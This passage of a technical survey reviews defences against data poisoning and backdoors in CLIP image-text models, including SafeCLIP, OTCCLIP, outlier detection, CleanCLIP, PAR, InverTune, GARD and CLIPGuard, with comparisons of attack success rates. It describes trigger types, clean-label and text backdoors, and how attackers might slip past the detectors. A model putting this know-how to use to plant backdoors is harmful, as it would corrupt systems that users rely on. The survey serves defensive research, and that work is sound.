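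SafeCLIP then computes the cosine similarity $c_i$ of every pair and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results. The probability that a pair belongs to the curve with the higher mean is

$$
p_i=\frac{\pi_1\,N(c_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1)}{\pi_1\,N(c_i;\mu_1,\sigma_1)+\pi_2\,N(c_i;\mu_2,\sigma_2)}
$$

where $N$ is the height of a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, $\pi$ is the share of pairs under that curve, and curve 1 has the higher mean. Pairs with $p_i$ above 0.9 form the safe set, and all others count as risky. From then on, CLIP's loss applies only to safe pairs, while the images and captions of risky pairs go on training the two encoders separately. After each pass, SafeCLIP ranks the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data.

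On a million pairs, the first safe set contained 11.4% of the data, and its poisoning rate was 0.000375%, down from 0.05%, which is less than one poisoned pair on average. One slow pass worked better than none or two. With one pass, 0.09% of the poisoned pairs got into the safe set, compared with about 7% with two. With none, 12.28% got in, because the encoders had not yet learned which images and captions belong together.

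The main test used 48 passes over all 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, SafeCLIP reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 93.75% to 0% and that of a patch backdoor from 100% to 0%. At 0.15%, it reduced the success rate of a backdoor that slightly warps the image from 96% to 0%, and that of one that blends a faint second picture into the image from 100% to 0.3%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 19.4% to 18.2%. RoCLIP also blocked every attack on this dataset but scored 5.8% on ImageNet, although it had half as many passes and used the more computationally demanding matching schedule.

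At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, SafeCLIP's preparatory training no longer separated most poisoned pairs from clean ones. An attacker would have to poison 2 million pairs to reach that rate in a dataset the size of CLIP's, so this limit matters more for small fine-tuning sets than for web-scale training. The team also attacked the separate image training by adding triggers to pictures that kept their correct captions. SafeCLIP put 94.5% of these pictures in the risky set, and the trigger had no effect on a linear probe.

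### Comparing image patches with words

RoCLIP and SafeCLIP both compare one embedding per image with one per caption, which can hide a mismatch in the details. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces OTCCLIP, which keeps RoCLIP's pool but compares parts of the image with words of the caption.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving goods from several sources to several destinations as cheaply as possible. Here the image regions are the sources and the words are the destinations. Let $S_{uv}$ be the similarity between region $u$ and word $v$, and let $T_{uv}$ be the amount that moves between them. The distance between an image and a caption is essentially

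$$
\min_{T\ge 0}\;\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,(1-S_{uv})
$$

where every region has to send out its full share and every word has to receive its full share. (A further term smooths the solution so that a computer can find it quickly.)

Suppose an image has two regions, a dog and some grass, each with a weight of one half. One caption contains the words "dog" and "grass". The dog region has a similarity of 0.8 to "dog", the grass region has a similarity of 0.7 to "grass", and the other two similarities are 0.1. If distance is one minus similarity, the best plan matches each region to its own word, for a total distance of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. Another caption contains "bread" and "table". If both regions have a similarity of 0.1 to each of these words, every plan has a total distance of 0.9. OTCCLIP therefore assigns the image the "dog" and "grass" caption. It also adds loss terms that bring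 matching regions and words closer together.

Zhang and colleagues trained on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions for 32 passes. With their defence, the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 93.75% to 0%, and the rates for four kinds of backdoor, which had ranged from 71% to 99.3%, fell to at most 0.3%. On the smaller COCO dataset, 6.25% of targeted attacks still succeeded. Backdoored pairs made up 0.5% of the larger dataset and 5% of COCO. The paper gives two different poisoning rates for the targeted attacks, 0.05% and 0.5%. When they replaced the defence's optimal transport with ordinary similarity, 12.5% of targeted attacks succeeded.

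OTCCLIP scored 10.5% on ImageNet, compared with 9.6% for plain CLIP and 6.6% for RoCLIP. The CLIP and RoCLIP scores are identical to those in the 2023 RoCLIP paper. Zhang and colleagues presumably reused them, so differences in training may account for some of OTCCLIP's gain. They measured 2 hours 7 minutes per pass for OTCCLIP, 1 hour 23 minutes for RoCLIP and 4 hours 11 minutes for SafeCLIP. The SafeCLIP figure conflicts with the SafeCLIP paper, which reports that a pass takes about as long as an ordinary one and that the total overhead is 30%.

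In a further test, the attacker adjusted the trigger's pixels to reduce the transport distance between each poisoned image and its caption. With the defence in place, the attack success rate was 0% on two datasets. Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the adjusted triggers work without the defence, so the attack may have been weak to begin with.

Ishmam and Thomas, in *Semantic Shield*, also work with image patches, but they bring in knowledge from outside the training pair. They ask Vicuna, an open language model, to list visible features that fit a caption or object class, such as paws and fur for a dog, and keep the five of 25 that best match the image. Training then changes in three ways:

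- An extra loss brings image patches closer to the features they match.
- A second one discourages the image encoder from attending to patches that match no feature.
- Each pair's contribution to CLIP's loss is multiplied by the strength of its best match between a patch and a feature.

Suppose a picture of a car has a checkerboard trigger and a caption about bananas. No patch of the picture looks like banana peel, so the pair gets little weight in training. The checkerboard also matches nothing on the list, so the encoder learns to ignore it.

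The tests used COCO and Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, with a poisoning rate of 0.01%. Ishmam and Thomas used 100 triggered images as search queries and counted how often a caption from the attacker's class came first. On COCO, the defence reduced this rate from 90.66% to 0.9% for a patch and from 100% to 0% for two nearly invisible triggers. Aligning patches with features was not enough by itself, because one of the nearly invisible triggers still brought an attacker's caption into the top ten 88.38% of the time.

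They also paired dog pictures with boat captions, as in the class-level attacks on search, at a rate of 0.24%. The share of boat queries that returned a dog in the first ten results fell from 82% to 2.54%. Ordinary searches on COCO worked about as well as before. On Flickr30k, performance dropped more in one case. With two such attacks at once, 62.1% of image queries returned a correct caption in the first ten results, compared with 68.4% for a clean model.

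Semantic Shield started from an image encoder already trained on millions of labelled ImageNet images, so these results don't show how well it would work when training from scratch. Ishmam and Thomas expect it to work less well on charts, where a caption suggests few visible features. An attacker could also try to manipulate the language model through the caption.

### Results from other groups

The teams that designed these defences nearly always report attack success rates close to zero, but other groups testing RoCLIP and SafeCLIP have found much higher rates. The table compares success rates for targeted poisoning with a ResNet-50 image encoder on data from Conceptual Captions.

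| Test | Training pairs | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | 1 million | 93.75% | 12.5% | not tested |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | 1 million | 93.75% | 0% | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 million | 93.75% | 56.25% | 6.25% |
| *ToxicTextCLIP*, older attack | 1 million | 62.5% | 33.3% | 25% |
| *ToxicTextCLIP*, its own attack | 1 million | 95.8% | 70.8% | 64.2% |
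| Huang and colleagues | 2.3 million | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is the weakest evidence, although it looks the most alarming, because Huang and colleagues attacked a single image. Their backdoor tests are more informative. Both defences stopped the patch trigger almost completely, but a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the image still worked 51.4% of the time against RoCLIP and 53.6% against SafeCLIP, compared with 75.9% without a defence. The SafeCLIP paper had reported 0.3% for the same kind of trigger. SafeCLIP again preserved clean accuracy, while RoCLIP typically lowered it from about 17% to 12–13%.

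*ToxicTextCLIP*'s attack, which selects and rewrites captions to suit the target class, got past both defences more often than the older attack did. The defences also weakened its text backdoors without removing them. With the trigger sentence in a query, a picture from the attacker's class ranked first 91.15% of the time under RoCLIP and 60.96% under SafeCLIP, compared with 98.68% without a defence. With a one-word trigger, the figures were 48.21% and 29.72%, compared with 92.66%. On the noisier YFCC data, the targeted attack succeeded 75% of the time under RoCLIP and 54.17% under SafeCLIP.

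These experiments trained for only ten passes, whereas SafeCLIP's designers used 48. SafeCLIP needs five or six passes for preparation alone and then enlarges its safe set slowly, so a short run may not test it fairly. The 64.2% is also odd, since no whole number of successes out of the 24 attacked images gives that percentage. Even so, the older attack succeeded 25% of the time under SafeCLIP in the same experiments, so unusually good captions can't be the only reason for the gap.

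Each of these groups used a somewhat different combination of poisoning rate, number of passes and learning rate. The defences probably reduce the risk in most settings, but how much depends on details that a developer facing an unknown attack can't tune for.

### Poisoned images as outliers

Huang and colleagues chose to find the poisoned pairs and delete them. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a CLIP model in the ordinary way on the suspect data, including any poison.
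2. Use it to embed the training images and captions.
3. Compare each image with a random batch of 2,048 pairs and measure how isolated it is.
4. Remove the most isolated images with their captions, and train a new model on the rest.

One of their measures of isolation is the simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from an embedding $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and let $N_k(q)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours. Then

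$$
\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}
$$

The score is close to 1 if a point's surroundings are about as crowded as those of its neighbours, and higher if they are emptier. For example, with $k=3$, a triggered image might be 0.80 from its third-nearest neighbour, while its three neighbours are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.50 from theirs. The ratios are then 2.0, 2.5 and 1.6, and the score is their mean, about 2.03. An ordinary image with a distance of 0.40 and the same three neighbours would score about 1.02. Huang and colleagues used $k=16$.

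Poisoned images look isolated, even though a backdoor makes triggered images cluster together, because the cluster lies far from everything else and its members are rare. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 pairs that contains one triggered image has an 81% chance of containing no other, in which case the image's nearest neighbours are clean and far away. The low poisoning rate that makes an attack on CLIP practical therefore also makes the poisoned images easier to detect.

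By this reasoning, detection should start to fail once a batch contains 17 triggered images (about 0.8% of the batch), because each would then have 16 close neighbours. In the experiments, however, SLOF still separated patch-triggered images from clean ones almost perfectly at 5%, perhaps because the triggered cluster is less dense than ordinary regions. At 10% it did little better than guessing, but raising $k$ to 256 restored nearly perfect detection.

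### Detection by trigger and encoder

The next table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 50%. The poisoning rate was 0.01% for targeted poisoning and for the patch on ResNet-50, 0.07% for the clean-label patch, and 0.1% in all other cases.

| Attack | Attack success, ResNet-50 | AUC of SLOF, ResNet-50 | Attack success, ViT-B/16 | AUC of SLOF, ViT-B/16 |
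|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 99.86% | 99.8% | 96.42% |
| Clean-label patch | 95.0% | 97.10% | 19.0% | 71.48% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 99.61% | 41.4% | 97.71% |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 83.8% | 99.85% | 12.2% | 96.59% |
| Blended picture | 75.9% | 99.88% | 95.8% | 88.43% |
| Repeating pattern | 67.3% | 99.69% | 82.9% | 97.33% |
| Three triggers, three targets | 74.7% | 98.74% | 36.2% | 86.16% |
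| Targeted poisoning | 100% | 99.96% | 100% | 98.51% |

In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on images whose captions already name the target. For example, a photograph of bananas gets a patch but keeps its accurate caption. Such an image should lie near other banana pictures, which probably explains why it is harder to detect. With ViT-B/16 the attack mostly failed, so the model may never have learned enough about the trigger to separate those images from the rest. Failure to learn the trigger can't be the whole reason, because SLOF easily found the warped images although the warp succeeded even less often.

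Even a detector with a high AUC can discard many clean pairs, since almost all of the data are clean. To catch 95% of the poisoned images, a developer using SLOF on ResNet-50 embeddings would also discard 0.25% of the clean pairs for the patch-triggered attack and 11% for the clean-label attack. With ViT-B/16, these figures rise to 23% and 79%. Replacing SLOF with the plain distance $d_k(q)$ on ViT-B/16 lowers the figure for the patch to 6% but raises it to 84% for the clean-label attack. Huang and colleagues suggest cleaning the data with a ResNet-50 and then training any other encoder on what remains.

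They also compared SLOF with other detectors. SafeCLIP's method of scoring pairs after its preparatory training had an AUC of 83.42% for the patch attack on ResNet-50 and 46.93% for the clean-label attack. A method from supervised learning that flags the pairs with the lowest training loss did worse than random guessing at detecting the patch attack.

SLOF also performed fairly well on other datasets. It reached 99.50% for the patch and 89.73% for the clean-label attack on Conceptual 12M, and 93.74% and 89.25% on RedCaps, a collection of pictures from Reddit.

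### Removing a tenth of the data

Scoring the 2.3 million pairs took 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, and training the first model took about 100 GPU hours. The method also requires training a second model, so it roughly doubles the compute needed for pre-training unless the developer uses a smaller model for detection.

To test the whole procedure, Huang and colleagues scored the pairs with a method closely related to SLOF that also accounts for the embeddings' local dimensionality. They then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the rest. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, this means discarding about 230,000 pairs to remove 230 poisoned ones.

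The success rate fell to 0% for the patch, the clean-label attack and targeted poisoning, and to below 1% for the warp, the blended picture and the repeating pattern. The photo filter still worked 9.6% of the time, and the attack with three triggers and three targets worked 15% of the time. Adding a second training objective that compares images with their nearest neighbours kept every attack's success rate at or below 0.3%.

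Clean accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. After the patch attack, it fell from 17.0% to 16.2%, and in four of the other cases it rose slightly. Many of the discarded pairs were probably useless, like the notices about missing images and the repeated birthday cakes that the same detector found in the unpoisoned dataset. A larger or more carefully filtered collection might contain less junk, and unusual images may matter more to a model that has to recognise rare things. The team tested seven datasets of fairly common categories, which wouldn't reveal a loss of accuracy on rare ones.

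Removing 1% of the pairs was enough to stop the patch trigger, and Huang and colleagues found that 5% was enough for the other triggers. But a developer who doesn't know whether an attack has taken place can't measure its success rate, and so has to guess what percentage to remove.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Huang and colleagues tested the defence against one attacker who knows the method and controls the training. The attacker adds the SLOF score of the poisoned images to the loss, so that the model learns to make them look ordinary. Detection improved instead, with the AUC rising from 99.86% to 100%. The team's explanation is that an image can blend in with one batch and still stand out in the next, and nobody can optimise against every possible batch.

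This tests only one strategy and an unlikely attacker, since someone who controls training doesn't need to evade a data filter. Someone who can only place pairs on the web can't change the loss, but can choose the images, the captions and the number of pairs. Published results suggest that some of these choices would matter. Truthful captions made poison harder to find on every dataset, and using several triggers with different targets left the most poison after filtering. Adding much more poison would also weaken the detector, but poisoning several per cent of a web-scale dataset is unrealistic.

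Huang and colleagues didn't test very small attacks, which may be the more serious gap. Their targeted test aimed about 230 pairs at one image, while Carlini and Terzis succeeded 40% of the time with three pairs in 3 million. A model that has only just learned to mislabel a photograph may not place it far from its neighbours, and a filter that misses one or two of the three pairs may leave enough for the attack to work.

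The detector also scores only images. In *ToxicTextCLIP*'s backdoors, the images are ordinary photographs of boats and the trigger is in the text, so the detector may find nothing unusual. The same formula could score caption embeddings, but this would need separate testing, because a fluent caption with one extra sentence may not be isolated the way a triggered image is.

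## Defences that repair or screen a trained model

Cleaning the training data doesn't help someone who downloads a finished checkpoint or who suspects an attack only after training. That person can try to repair the model by training it further, or leave it unchanged and check each image before classifying it.

### CleanCLIP adds a second task

In models trained from scratch on poisoned data, ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs hardly weakens a backdoor. CleanCLIP, the repair method that Bansal and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a second task to that fine-tuning. The computer makes an altered copy of each image, for example by changing its colours, and of each caption, for example by replacing or deleting words. The image encoder then has to match each image with its own altered copy, and the text encoder does the same with captions. Write $\tilde v_i$ and $\tilde t_i$ for the embeddings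 of the altered copies. The loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}-\frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,s\,v_i\cdot \tilde v_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{\,s\,v_i\cdot \tilde v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\,s\,t_i\cdot \tilde t_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{\,s\,t_i\cdot \tilde t_j}}\right]
$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is CLIP's usual loss and $\lambda$ is a weight, normally 1. The new terms never compare images with captions, so the team expected them to weaken the link between trigger and target caption while $\mathcal{L}$ kept the two encoders aligned.

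The method was tested on models trained from scratch on Conceptual Captions with 1,500 poisoned pairs. The repair used ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Trigger | Before repair | Usual loss only | New terms only | CleanCLIP | CleanCLIP with 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.9% | 10.5% | 53.0% |
| Noise blended over the image | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
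| Slight warp | 99.2% | 98.0% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Clean-label patch | 83.6% | 70.1% | 0.9% | 11.1% | 27.5% |

The new terms alone removed the backdoors most thoroughly, but they let the two encoders become less aligned, and clean accuracy fell from about 19% to 11–13%. Using both parts of the loss limited the drop to at most one percentage point. Patch triggers were harder to remove than the two triggers that cover the whole image, especially with little clean data.

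The team also measured how far the blended noise moved an image's embedding. For 500 ImageNet photographs, they computed the squared distance between the embeddings of each image and its triggered copy, which equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. The distance averaged 1.62 in the poisoned model (similarity 0.19), 0.57 after CleanCLIP (0.72) and 0.4 in a model trained on clean data (0.80). The noise therefore moved embeddings almost as little in the repaired model as in the clean one.

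However, the distance is only an indirect measure of the attack's success. The team also fine-tuned the image encoder as an ordinary classifier on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs. The average distance was then 0.71, larger than after CleanCLIP, yet the attack success rate was practically zero. The trigger still displaced images somewhat but no longer moved them to the target. This repair suits someone with labelled data and a fixed list of classes, but it gives up zero-shot classification.

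The source of the clean pairs affected the result in ways that would be hard to predict. With 100,000 pairs from COCO, the patch still worked 29.3% of the time and the blended noise never did. With pairs from SBU Captions, the patch worked 2.5% of the time and the blended noise 19.7%. Clean accuracy fell to about 15% with either source. On OpenAI's much more accurate checkpoint, backdoored by fine-tuning, CleanCLIP cut the success rate from 94.6% to 17% using 250,000 clean pairs.

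A model's original training objective may matter even more, as Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) argue in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*. They trained models on 3 million and 6 million image-caption pairs with several objectives, then applied CleanCLIP. They found that when the original objective was stronger than CLIP's basic one, CleanCLIP failed to remove the poison even after extensive tuning. This is a serious limitation because recent encoders such as SigLIP 2 add further tasks to the matching of images and captions, so a repair developed on plain CLIP models may not work on them.

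### Stripes, triangles and watermarks

CleanCLIP's altered copies may also protect against only some kinds of trigger. Singh, Croce and Hein point out in *Perturb and Recover* that the usual test triggers are random noise, which resembles the distortions in the altered copies, so an encoder that learns to ignore the distortions may ignore the trigger too. To test this, they replaced the noise with regular patterns: coloured stripes one pixel wide, faint triangles, and the word "Watermarked" in red.

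The paper that introduced PAR tested it on OpenAI's ResNet-50 checkpoint, which was poisoned with 2,000 triggered pairs among 400,000 and then repaired with 250,000 clean pairs. The table compares PAR with CleanCLIP by attack success rate on ImageNet.

| Trigger | Before repair | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise over the image | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
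| Stripes over the image | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Triangles over the image | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| Written watermark | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

CleanCLIP did much worse against triggers made of regular patterns, even though an attacker needs no knowledge of the model to make them. When Singh and colleagues added stripes to CleanCLIP's augmentations, the attack success rate fell from 61.8% to 0.1% for stripes over the image, but only from 42.4% to 34.6% for the watermark. A defender relying on such augmentations would therefore have to guess the trigger in advance.

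PAR, short for "perturb and recover", doesn't rely on strong alterations. It forces the embeddings of clean images and captions away from where the poisoned model had put them, while CLIP's loss keeps matching pairs together. Let $v_i^{0}$ and $t_i^{0}$ be the poisoned model's embeddings. PAR measures the average displacement

$$
S_v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert v_i-v_i^{0}\rVert^2,\qquad S_t=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert t_i-t_i^{0}\rVert^2
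$$

and minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(h(S_v)+h(S_t)\big)
$$

where $h(S)$ equals $S$ up to a threshold and zero above it. Once both displacements pass the threshold, only CLIP's loss remains and the model recovers its accuracy. The team set the threshold at 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine similarity of about -0.08 between an embedding and its old position. Each embedding therefore ends up roughly at right angles to where it was.

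The model can stay accurate after such a large move because classification depends only on similarities between images and texts. If both encoders' outputs rotate together, every similarity stays the same. That includes the similarity between triggered images and the target prompt, so the loss doesn't guarantee that the backdoor disappears, although experiments suggest that it usually weakens.

Some of PAR's advantage over CleanCLIP comes from its training schedule, which starts with a high learning rate. Raising CleanCLIP's learning rate by half cut the striped patch's success rate from 62.3% to 16.8% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points. When PAR used CleanCLIP's schedule, the striped patch still succeeded 51.5% of the time, so PAR's lead shrank from 20 points to 11. The lead remained large for stripes over the whole image, which succeeded 25.4% of the time after PAR and 61.8%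 after CleanCLIP.

PAR also worked on larger and newer encoders, though unevenly. On a ViT-L/14 checkpoint, it cut the striped patch's success rate from 100% to 0% but lowered clean accuracy from 73.5% to 65.8%. CleanCLIP left the patch's success rate at 84.5%. On a SigLIP model, the same trigger still worked 36.6% of the time after PAR and 56.8% after CleanCLIP. Applying PAR to a ResNet-50 checkpoint with no backdoor lowered its accuracy from 59.6% to 54.3%, so a developer who repairs a model as a precaution loses accuracy just as one with a poisoned model does.

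### Reconstructing the trigger

Both methods change the model without finding out what is wrong with it. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues first look for the attacker's target and then for a pattern that activates the backdoor. Their method has three steps.

The first step searches for a single pattern that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, regardless of which wrong classes it predicts. The errors should be spread over many classes in a clean model, but in a backdoored one they concentrate on the target class because activating the backdoor is an easy way to cause errors. In a test with "mushroom" as the target, the share of images labelled as mushrooms rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2 points, for agaric, a kind of mushroom.

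The second step optimises a pattern and a mask, much like Huang and colleagues' birthday cake search. The triggered images should match the target text while looking similar to the originals and keeping nearby embeddings, and the mask should stay small. The reconstructed pattern needn't look like the attacker's trigger. For BadCLIP, the 2024 attack with a trigger fitted to the model, it worked 89.7% of the time, against 98.4% for the original trigger.

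The third step compares the network's internal activations with and without the reconstructed trigger, and selects the layers and units that react most. Only those units are open to retraining. Write $a_k(x)$ for the activation of selected unit $k$, $x'$ for the image with the reconstructed trigger, and $C$ and $C^{0}$ for the current and original tables of similarities between clean images and texts. Training minimises

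$$
\sum_{k}\big(a_k(x)-a_k(x')\big)^2+\beta\,\lVert C-C^{0}\rVert^2
$$

so the selected units stop reacting to the trigger while ordinary similarities stay put. InverTune used 50,000 ImageNet images in total, but this last step took only 200 updates on a single batch of 64.

On a ResNet-50 checkpoint backdoored with BadCLIP, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 98.4% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.3%. In the same test, PAR left the attack's success rate at 17.8% and CleanCLIP at 75.2%, with ten times as much clean data. Reconstructing the trigger was essential, because the attack still succeeded 54.3% of the time when the error-causing pattern from the first step was used instead.

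The method depends on identifying the target or something close to it. When Sun and colleagues tested the repair with "agaric" instead of the true target, "mushroom", the attack success rate was only 1.0%, but with the unrelated class "bee" it was 78.9%. The search also covers only the 1,000 ImageNet classes, although a caption can name anything. Sun and colleagues argue that some class on the list will usually be close enough in meaning, but this argument is less convincing for a brand or a named person.

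### GARD and a comparison on the same models

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) showed in *GARD* that InverTune's first step, identifying the attack's target, can fail when the trigger covers the whole image. They replaced BadCLIP's patch with a faint full-image pattern and kept "banana" as the target. InverTune, which uses a patch to search for the target, identified "screen" instead. The attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time after InverTune's repair, compared with 3.5% when the researchers supplied the correct target.

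GARD skips both the target and the trigger. For each clean image $x$, it searches for two changes that move the embedding as far as possible: a faint pattern over the whole image, giving $x_1$, and a 32-by-32-pixel patch in the centre, giving $x_2$. It then trains the model to put both versions back where the clean image was, by minimising

$$
\mathcal{L}+0.8\operatorname{mean}_x\big[1-\cos(f(x_1),f(x))\big]+0.8\operatorname{mean}_x\big[1-\cos(f(x_2),f(x))\big]
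$$

where the two added terms treat $f(x)$ as fixed. The search and the repair alternate, so each round targets whatever the model is still most sensitive to. Removing the patch term left BadCLIP at 99.8%. Removing the whole-image term left BadVision, an attack with a faint trigger over the whole image, at 36.6%.

Wang and colleagues applied each repair to the same backdoored copies of OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The table gives clean accuracy for the model with the BadCLIP backdoor, and the last three columns give the remaining attack success rate.

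| Repair | Clean data | Clean accuracy | Plain patch | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 60.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 500,000 pairs | 57.0% | 44.1% | 89.6% | 38.1% |
| CleanCLIP | 500,000 pairs | 54.8% | 31.5% | 77.5% | 18.4% |
| PAR | 500,000 pairs | 53.7% | 41.2% | 19.6% | 11.8% |
| InverTune | 50,000 images | 58.0% | 6.1% | 4.7% | 55.7% |
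| GARD | 20,000 labelled images | 61.0% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

When every method was limited to the 20,000 images GARD uses, BadCLIP's attack success rate stayed above 99% after ordinary fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and PAR, but fell to 4.2% after InverTune. GARD was the fastest, taking 42 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 93 for InverTune and 215 for CleanCLIP.

GARD's clean accuracy is probably inflated because it trains on labelled ImageNet photographs with prompts naming their classes, and the accuracy test uses the same classes. Fine-tuning on those images with CLIP's loss alone raised accuracy to 62.7%. On image-text retrieval, where GARD used 20,000 ordinary captioned images, its clean performance was lower than InverTune's for five of the six attacks.

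Some backdoors that seemed weak in classification tests were also much more effective in retrieval. After PAR, BadCLIP succeeded 19.6% of the time in classification but 99.3% in retrieval. Singh and colleagues found the same pattern with their triangle trigger on ViT-B/32, which succeeded 15.9% of the time in classification and 91.5% in retrieval. Their retrieval test counted an attack as successful if a target caption appeared anywhere in the first five results, which is easier than ranking first. A developer who plans to use an encoder for search can't rely on a repair that has passed only a classification test.

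The same repair can also score very differently in different studies. When CleanCLIP was used against BadCLIP on ViT-B/32, the attack's remaining success rate was 19.6% in tests by Singh and colleagues, 79.4% in the InverTune paper and 77.5% in the GARD paper. With PAR, the rates were 18.2%, 76.4% and 19.6% respectively. The gap between PAR's last two results is hard to explain, because both tests used the same target class and the GARD team took PAR's learning rates from the InverTune paper. Tuning accounts for some of the variation. On ResNet-50, Singh and colleagues used new settings for CleanCLIP and reduced BadCLIP's success rate to 40.1%, whereas BadCLIP's designers had reported 89.6% at almost the same clean accuracy. Only comparisons within one study are much help in judging which repair is better, and even those may favour the method developed by the team that ran the test.

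### Checking images as they arrive

A company that gets its encoder through an online service can't retrain it, but can examine each image before trusting the answer. *BDETCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024), an early method of this kind, compares how well an image matches sensible and misleading descriptions of a class. An ordinary photograph of a banana should match the sensible descriptions much better. The embedding of a triggered image depends mostly on the trigger, so changing the description should make less difference.

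Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP*, use a related clue. A real banana photograph lies close to "a photo of a banana" and also to other ways of saying the same thing. A triggered picture of a car, they found, lies close to the target caption but far from its paraphrases, which they call shallow matching. Their detector works in three stages:

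1. Let the model classify the image, and collect texts that mean the same as the predicted one.
2. Use the embeddings of those texts to define a low-dimensional subspace, and find the region in it that best separates ordinary images from triggered ones.
3. Measure how far the image lies from that region, and flag it if the distance is large.

Song and colleagues report that this detector clearly outperformed earlier ones against leading attacks. An attacker might respond by making triggered images match the paraphrases more closely. The varied captions that poisoners already use should have this effect, so the detector most needs to withstand attacks that use them.

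A third approach repairs the image. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, describe CLIPGuard, which needs no access to the model's weights. It covers one cell of a grid at a time and records how much the embedding moves. In the most sensitive cells, a segmentation model outlines separate objects or shapes, and an image-editing program paints over each in turn. Every shape $r$ gets the score

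$$
\alpha\,\lVert f(x_r)-f(x)\rVert+\beta\operatorname{mean}_{t}\big[\cos(f(x),t)-\cos(f(x_r),t)\big]
$$

where $x_r$ is the image with that shape painted over and the mean runs over the embeddings $t$ of the prompts that the model ranked highest. A high score means that the shape was largely responsible for the answer, so CLIPGuard classifies the repainted image instead.

On STL-10, CLIPGuard reduced the success rate of a patch trigger from 98.2% to 2.9% and that of BadCLIP from 98.2% to 3.3%. It also reduced the success rate of attacks that write a misleading word in the picture, which need no backdoor, from 95.3% to 5.0%. Clean accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, presumably because the object being classified is also a region that strongly affects the answer. The success rate of a noise trigger covering the whole image fell from 97.3% to 6.2%, though it is less clear why painting over regions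 should stop such a trigger.

The attacker in these tests had poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning images, compared with 0.01% in the experiments that trained models from scratch, and both datasets had only ten classes. The paper's comparison with other repairs on ImageNet images is also unreliable, because several of its figures for CleanCLIP and PAR are identical to those that Singh and colleagues had published for a different encoder and different triggers.

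CLIPGuard took 0.16 seconds per image on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on ImageNet with the recommended grid. That may be fast enough for screening uploads one at a time, but one graphics card would take about 30 years to screen a billion ImageNet-sized images for a search engine. The method also requires access to the embeddings, so it won't work with a service that returns only a label.

### How clean the clean data must be

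Nearly all the repairs start from data the defender trusts, and GARD is very sensitive to mistakes in that data. Wang and colleagues added a few triggered images with the target label to GARD's 20,000 clean images, then repaired a BadCLIP model. One such image raised the attack's success rate after repair from 0.8% to 19.0%, two raised it to 68.7%, and twenty raised it to 98.8%. Clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 61% throughout, so a defender could not have detected the problem from it.

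PAR seemed to tolerate contaminated data better in a similar test. With 50 triggered pairs among 250,000, a trigger of stripes over the image worked 10.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% when the data was fully clean. But this backdoor was easier to remove. People can check GARD's 20,000 labelled photographs much more easily than PAR's 250,000 web captions, and a car labelled as a mushroom would stand out.

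A defender could instead generate the repair data. Singh and colleagues repaired a ViT-B/32 model with 250,000 synthetic images and captions, and the striped patch's success rate fell to 15.9%, compared with 50.1% for real pairs. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 50.0% instead of 54.4%. Using synthetic data rules out poison planted on the web, provided that the image generator is clean.

A defender also can't test a repair the way the researchers did. The researchers had planted the backdoor in every trial, so they could check for it afterwards with the right trigger, which a company with a suspicious checkpoint doesn't know. InverTune's first step comes closest to such a test, because a strong concentration of errors on one class is a warning sign. But it failed on whole-image triggers, so a model without that concentration may still have a backdoor.

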